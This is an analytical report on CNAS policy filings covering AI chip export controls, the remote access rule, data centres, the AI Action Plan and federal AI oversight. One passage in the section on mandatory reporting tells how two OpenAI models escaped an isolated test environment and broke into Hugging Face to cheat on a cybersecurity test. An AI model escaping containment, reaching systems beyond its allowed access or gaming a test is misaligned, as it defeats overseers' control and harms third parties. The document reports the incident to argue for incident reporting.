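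Cato's argument is weaker against the weight control than against the chip caps. A customer in Brazil can use an American model online, generating data and revenue, while the weights stay in the United States. American companies could also have sent weights to most countries under the exception for their own models. Chip caps, however, may push a country short of local computing power to another supplier. The CNAS researchers accepted part of that point when they asked for easy access to small quantities of chips. They disagreed with Cato mainly about the few buyers large enough to change who leads in AI.

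### Rescission, and chip sales to China

The Blaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands* reports that the administration called the Framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The CNAS researchers had also complained of complexity, but wanted the protections kept during any revision. The replacement took 18 months, during which the ban on shipping the most advanced chips to China stayed in force but cloud rentals remained legal.

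The administration also loosened the ban itself. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but by August it had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell a range of chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS allowed case-by-case licences for the much stronger H200. A 25% tariff, collected when the chips pass through the United States for testing, works as an export fee.

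The January rule capped sales of each chip to China at half the number sold to American customers. Egan and Sanders estimated that this would let China buy the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, compared with domestic production of about 390,000 in 2026. They harshly criticised the safeguards, which relied on companies such as Alibaba to screen their own cloud customers even though Chinese law obliges those companies to help the military. This objection is weaker for the know-your-customer condition in the April 2025 comments, because a Malaysian operator answers to a different government and needs American licences to expand.

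According to Egan and Sanders, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told companies to buy them only when necessary.

### The remote access rule

Pressure to restrict rentals grew during 2026. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over cloud access, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). By May, the Carnegie Endowment counted more than $21 billion of investment by large cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of that capacity for five to seven years. American officials also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating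 Megaspeed in 2024, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rescission came later, so it cannot be blamed for that case.

In November 2026, BIS (2026) released an interim final rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries. Unusually, BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. CNAS responded with a commentary, *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*. The main terms appear in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

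- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.
- Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
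- Most of the Diffusion Framework, including the weight control, formally disappears.

The threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The company in the Malaysian example has 25,000, far above the threshold. But 760 chips are still useful, because in five months they could supply the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported using for V3.

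The rule has other gaps. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance, which owns a large stake in that business, could use this exemption. An operator may struggle to tell whether a customer's chips are ranking videos or training a language model. The rule also applies to chip exports, so it seems not to cover rentals inside the United States.

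The administration adopted something close to the CNAS researchers' fallback, but with a much lower threshold than "frontier levels" suggests. Members of Congress and other think tanks had pressed for similar limits, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the filing influenced the policy. The government is also still willing to control models. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 through a targeted decision rather than a general compute threshold.

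### Data centres on Energy Department land

Export controls on chips matter less if companies cannot get enough electricity to build data centres at home. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), Withers, Egan and Michaels told the Energy Department that slow permitting would push companies to build critical AI infrastructure overseas. They supported the department's plan to offer its land for data centres and made two main requests.

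One recommendation was to put security first when choosing sites, and to work with other agencies and industry on protections beyond ordinary commercial standards, because thieves and saboteurs would target data centres that hold powerful models. Federal land offers guards and fences, but a secure site isn't enough because hackers can steal model weights remotely.

The authors' other request was for faster and more predictable environmental review. They suggested that the department study common effects once for many projects instead of repeating the work at each site, and that it state early which projects qualify for exemptions from detailed review. They wanted this guidance to be legally robust, because a shortcut that is overturned in court can take more time than it saves.

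In July 2025 the department selected four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The same month, President Trump ordered agencies to make more use of review exemptions for data centres and to open federal land to them. Both steps fit the filing's advice on speed, but the order did much less to address theft and sabotage.

### Tariffs on imported chips

On 27 May 2025, a week after the Energy Department filing, Gertz and Withers responded to the Commerce Department's Section 232 investigation with CNAS's *Semiconductor Imports and U.S. National Security* (2025). They agreed that China's growing role in chip supply was a danger but warned against remedies that would raise American costs. They argued that more expensive chips would slow data centre construction and make the United States less attractive for training and running large models. Higher prices would also hurt the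 armed forces, because defence manufacturers use many commercial chips.

If computing equipment makes up 60% of a data centre's cost, a 25% tariff on that equipment adds about 15% to the total. A company could avoid the added cost by building in another country, which the Energy Department filing was meant to prevent.

Gertz and Withers proposed that the government learn more about supply chains and make an agreement with allies to create a shared market of trusted chip suppliers. Manufacturers in such a market could sell enough to keep investing without relying on China.

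The president's first tariff, in January 2026, covered only the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, mainly to collect the fee on sales to China. It exempted chips for American data centres, which therefore avoided the cost Gertz and Withers had feared. Chips became scarce anyway. A CNAS (2026) report from May found that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, because demand had exceeded manufacturing capacity. The administration has also started Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains among trusted partners, which has a similar purpose to the proposed agreement.

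### Selling American AI abroad

The AI Exports Program addressed the fifth objective of the April comments. President Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department asked how groups of companies should sell "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, cloud services, models and applications. Egan, Gertz, Daniel Remler and Ruby Scanlon replied for CNAS in December, noting that Alibaba and Huawei were already marketing an "AI in a box" to countries with less technical expertise.

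The central suggestion was to concentrate scarce public money on "swing markets", countries where private companies may invest less than the strategic value and medium-term economic potential would justify. This test keeps subsidies away from sales that would happen anyway, but officials would have to judge what companies would have done without help, and applicants have an incentive to say they need it. The comments also proposed that participants follow security rules suited to their role, so that a chip supplier and an application developer would have different duties.

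They warned that large H200 sales to China would undercut the programme. Chinese manufacturers made too few AI chips to meet demand at home, which left little to export. If Chinese companies could fill that demand with H200s, Huawei would have more chips to sell in the same swing markets. This is plausible, but it depends on China letting the H200s in. The administration issued its H200 rule four weeks later.

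The Commerce Department invited proposals in March 2026 and opened applications in April. Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri argued in CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) that success might depend on foreign governments' wish to control their own AI. They recommended favouring bids with credible local partners and helping to pay for technology that hides a customer's data even from the cloud provider. They also cautioned governments against keeping everything within their own borders. Iranian strikes on the UAE had knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the region, and local data rules had limited the use of backups abroad.

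The remote access rule now complicates that effort. An American cloud company can still bring advanced chips into Brazil or Indonesia without a licence, but a local company needs one. This helps keep the chips under American management, but it also gives governments that want their own AI industry a reason to consider the Chinese alternative.

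## The 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan and federal research

The filings on chips and exports dealt mainly with what foreign buyers could obtain. In March 2025, CNAS researchers also advised the White House on how to treat American AI developers.

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office and ordered a new AI Action Plan three days later. OSTP, the White House science office, collected public comments from 6 February to 15 March, with help from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. The plan's stated aims were to strengthen American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies.

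### Promote and protect

Chilukuri and colleagues organised their reply around the phrase "promote and protect". The government would promote American AI by helping companies build and sell it, and protect it by keeping chips, models and research out of adversaries' hands. The two aims can conflict, since tighter security costs money and slows the companies the government is trying to help.

The 17 recommendations fall under five themes: promoting the American advantage, protecting it, monitoring and shaping frontier AI, leading in AI and biology, and speeding up military adoption. Those on frontier AI call for the government to get better at understanding new models and to take an "agile, pro-innovation approach to AI risk management". That phrase is vague, but *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), co-written by two of the eight authors, later clarified it somewhat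 by proposing that agencies plan their responses to specific AI dangers in advance, so that they could act quickly if one appeared.

The March comments also recommended research on making models more reliable, and regular talks with China on AI security through an existing working group. Neither government gains from an accident or from a terrorist with a biological weapon, so talks can make sense even in a filing about beating China.

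Their biological safeguards applied mostly to industries other than AI. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, and cloud laboratories run experiments for remote customers. Screening at these companies can stop an attacker at the point where a design becomes a physical substance. It works whichever AI model the attacker used, including an open-weight model without safeguards. But in October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins such as ricin to get past DNA companies' screening software, and Egan and colleagues reported that some fixes were still incomplete that November.

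Few of the 17 recommendations would have imposed binding requirements on AI developers. The closest is a proposal to work with companies to "uplift security requirements" at labs and data centres. These requirements could be set by law, by contract or by an industry standard. None of the 17 calls for licences, compulsory testing, incident reports or new liability for harm.

CNAS authors had asked for more before the March filing. Two of its eight authors, Michael Depp and Caleb Withers, had co-written the 2023 filing that proposed a regulator for frontier AI. The March filing also drew on CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), published on inauguration day. That paper recommended reporting and capability testing for the models that take the most compute to train, and "explicit authority" to keep dangerous ones from adversaries. The March filing replaced that authority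 with a "capability to protect highly sensitive capabilities". The authors may have changed their minds, or may have left out proposals they expected this White House to reject.

### The recommendations and the Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In the table, "adopted" means the plan included something close to the recommendation. Agencies still had to carry out the plan.

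| March 2025 recommendation | July 2025 Action Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track secure AI infrastructure | Faster permits, federal land, limits on adversaries' equipment | Adopted |
| Attract AI talent from around the world | Training for American workers; nothing on attracting foreign researchers | Absent |
| Write a strategy to promote US AI globally | Export packages of chips, models and applications | Adopted |
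| Remove censorship from Chinese open models | Tests of Chinese models for censorship, but no removal | Partly adopted |
| Create a President's Council on AI | No such council | Absent |
| Improve chip export controls | Location checks on chips, more enforcement | Adopted |
| Raise security requirements for labs and data centres | Cooperation with developers against hackers and insiders | Partly adopted |
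| Assess open-weight risks and be able to protect sensitive capabilities | Tests of frontier models, but no new means of protection | Partly adopted |
| Strengthen government's understanding of frontier AI | Model evaluations, expert hiring, intelligence on foreign projects | Adopted |
| Manage risk in an agile, pro-innovation way | Trial zones for new tools; evaluations to help apply existing law | Partly adopted |
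| Fund research on robustness and reliability | A defence research programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Adopted |
| Talk regularly with China about AI security | Efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies | Absent |
| Improve screening at cloud labs and gene synthesis companies | Enforced screening for federally funded buyers of DNA, but not for cloud labs | Partly adopted |
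| Make biodefence spending faster and more adaptable | No equivalent | Absent |
| Issue a political declaration on AI in biotechnology | No equivalent | Absent |
| Research technical safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons | Evaluations of biological risk | Partly adopted |
| Speed up military adoption of AI | Regular comparisons with rivals' adoption, and changes in response | Adopted |

The plan adopted six of the recommendations, partly adopted six and left out five. Another reader might classify a few of them differently, especially the vaguer ones. The gap on cloud laboratories matters more than it may appear, because the plan also recommended federal investment in automated cloud labs. The government would therefore help build more of them without the customer checks the CNAS authors wanted.

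In CNAS's annotated copy of the plan, next to the passage on testing Chinese models for censorship, Depp wrote that the government should also support people who release versions with the censorship removed. "This mirrors a recommendation we submitted", he added. He was referring to the support for uncensored versions, which the plan left out, and was not claiming that the White House had followed CNAS's advice.

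### Why the overlap doesn't show influence

OSTP received 10,068 responses that it counted as relevant, and many commenters wanted the same things. The Institute for Progress (IFP) organised its submission under six headings, including data centres, reliability research, government capacity to evaluate models, foreign talent and export controls. Four of the six CNAS recommendations that the plan adopted match one of those headings. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), offered ways to build trust in American AI, deny advantages to adversaries and adapt as the technology changes. The first two aims are close to "promote and protect", and the third adds agility.

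These groups also cite each other. The CNAS paper behind the March filing cites an IFP report co-written by Tim Fist, who had been lead author on CNAS's 2023 filing. An idea that appears in both groups' work may therefore have a single origin.

Three of the five recommendations missing from the plan called for specific actions: setting up a presidential council, using the working group with China and issuing a political declaration. The adopted ones are mostly broad goals that an administration seeking AI dominance would probably have pursued anyway. Both CNAS and IFP asked for foreign talent, but the plan left it out. The White House seems to have chosen what fitted its existing priorities. An unusual proposal that appeared first in the filing and then in the plan would be better evidence of influence, but the plan adopted only part of the closest candidate, on Chinese censorship.

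### What public research money is for

OSTP's second request, open from 29 April to 29 May 2025, concerned a new strategic plan for federal AI research. According to NITRD, the plan would cover the next three to five years and replace the Biden administration's 2023 version.

Withers and Spencer Michaels argued in the filing CNAS published that June that private money is essential but leaves gaps. They proposed that the government give priority to research that does the following:

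- informs US policy
- helps agencies carry out policy
- lacks a commercial reason for companies to pursue it or publish it
- supports foundational AI research

The third test is the most useful because it covers publication. A company may study how its models fail and keep the results secret, leaving universities, rivals and the government to repeat the work, so public funding can make sense even where private researchers are already studying the same problem. The first two tests are looser, since almost any study of AI could inform some policy.

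Withers and Michaels cited estimates that American firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times the $9.3 billion invested by Chinese firms. These figures show an American lead in private investment, but they exclude Chinese state funding and don't separate spending on reliability research from spending on new products. They also seem to omit much of what the largest companies spend, since Egan and colleagues reported that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI development and infrastructure in 2025. None of these figures show which research companies neglect, which is what the case for public funding depends on.

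Evaluations are the strongest example. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the tester must know which information is dangerous, and much of that information is classified. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on such tests since early 2024. A government tester also has no product to sell and can repeat the same test for years.

The case for federal funding is less clear for interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Withers and Michaels argued that armed forces and agencies take serious risks when they rely on systems they cannot explain. But AI companies already have some commercial reason to study their models, and several employ interpretability researchers. Federal funding is easier to justify where the government's needs differ from those of ordinary customers, as in intelligence analysis, or where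 companies would not share their findings.

The comments also called for expanding the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation pilot that gives researchers access to computing power. They acknowledged that it offers only a fraction of the computing power leading companies have. University researchers cannot train frontier models with it, but they can study smaller models and check companies' published claims.

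Finally, they argued for research that would be useful mainly if AI kept improving fast. They conceded that fast progress was not guaranteed, but said such research would be most valuable in the future where AI mattered most. A project with a 30% chance of being needed can still be worth more than a certain but minor improvement. Events since then have supported their reasoning. In July 2026, for example, an AI model settled a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

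The Action Plan came out a month after this filing and included several of the same priorities, including interpretability research, the shared computing programme and more work on evaluations. The plan also called for meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare evaluation methods, according to AGORA's copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

### From voluntary cooperation to mandatory reporting

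CNAS researchers gradually became more willing to support imposing duties on developers. In the July 2025 annotations, Janet Egan welcomed the plan's cooperation with companies on security, but added that "mandatory requirements may ultimately be needed" in the longer term. She argued that companies lack the threat intelligence to judge what a foreign spy agency might do to them.

By November, Egan, Michaels and Withers doubted that voluntary commitments would last. Safeguards become more expensive as models become more dangerous, while competition gives companies a reason to cut costs. Google had promised in 2024 to report publicly on its systems' capabilities. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, but took three weeks to publish a brief description and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

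They also showed how quickly the danger could grow. On a test of practical virology, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo outscored 43% of experts in 2023, and its o3 model outscored 94% in 2025. Most virologists in a survey had expected no model to match a top team until after 2030.

Even so, the three authors asked OSTP to prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary methods "prove inadequate", rather than proposing mandatory tests immediately. They also wanted Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and they again proposed talking to adversaries, this time about responding to AI incidents.

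Then, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in until about a week later, when Hugging Face described it publicly.

Ruby Scanlon and Egan responded in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) by calling for mandatory incident reporting, including incidents that never leave a company's own systems. They also wanted companies to report on their monitoring and security practices. This second duty matters because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

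### Executive Order 14409 and the testing centre

Federal AI policy has remained mostly voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. He had cancelled an earlier signing, reportedly after technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final text as narrower than the first.

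Under the order, agencies create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

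Compared with the CNAS proposals, the order has two gaps. Only cyber ability makes a model "covered", so a model that was dangerous mainly in biology would be excluded. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, but a company may use a powerful model internally for months without planning to release it. Scanlon and Egan therefore asked the White House to extend the framework to internal models. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders couldn't check how officials had handled either gap.

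The government has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On lab security, a presidential memorandum of 5 June told defence and intelligence officials to work with industry through shared information, joint testing and technical support, which is still the cooperative approach that Egan thought might not be enough.

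CNAS researchers had expected a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The Action Plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and Withers hoped in July 2025 that this would give it "renewed confidence and credibility". Egan and colleagues later proposed making it the lead agency for AI risks. But Executive Order 14409 gave the main decision to the NSA and did not mention CAISI, although officials must consult its parent agency.

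According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the administration fired one director of CAISI within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

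The centre's budget is about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. Scanlon and Egan cited recommendations of $59 million to $100 million from three think tanks, including CNAS. More money would help with testing, but it would not make companies submit their models or make the centre publish its findings.

### Too little regulation, or too much?

Some critics would consider the CNAS approach too weak. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), which answered the same request as the March filing, called today's AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned against accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Voluntary testing requires a good deal of such faith. The Congressional Research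 Service pointed out that this kind of testing leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

Egan, Michaels and Withers give the best reply, which is that early rules have to rely on predictions, and badly aimed ones could burden American companies without making anyone safer. They wanted the government to learn more first and have stronger measures ready. This is sensible, but officials would be judging whether voluntary disclosure works mainly from what companies chose to disclose, so a company that hid its failures would make the system look successful. Scanlon and Egan's 2026 proposal is better than the 2025 plan because mandatory incident reporting fixes much of that problem.

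Others think that even modest oversight invites too much government. The Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) called "permissionless" AI development key to the country's economy and security. On this view, each small duty makes the next one easier to impose. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) lends this some support, since it advised clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. CNAS's own comments moved from no reporting duty in March 2025 to a mandatory one in July 2026.

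Egan and colleagues replied that a serious accident would bring harsher rules than careful preparation would. They pointed to nuclear power, where the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But by their own account, the public turned against the industry even though the safety systems at Three Mile Island worked and nobody died. This weakens the example, because it suggests that good safeguards may not prevent a backlash. Their other example, aviation, fits better because early airlines asked for federal safety rules to win over nervous passengers. Egan and colleagues conceded, though, that aircraft fail in more obvious ways than AI does.

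A more direct answer to the Alliance for the Future is that under incident reporting, a developer can still train and release a model without official permission, and has to file a report only if something goes seriously wrong. California already requires frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state, so a federal requirement would add little work for many of them.
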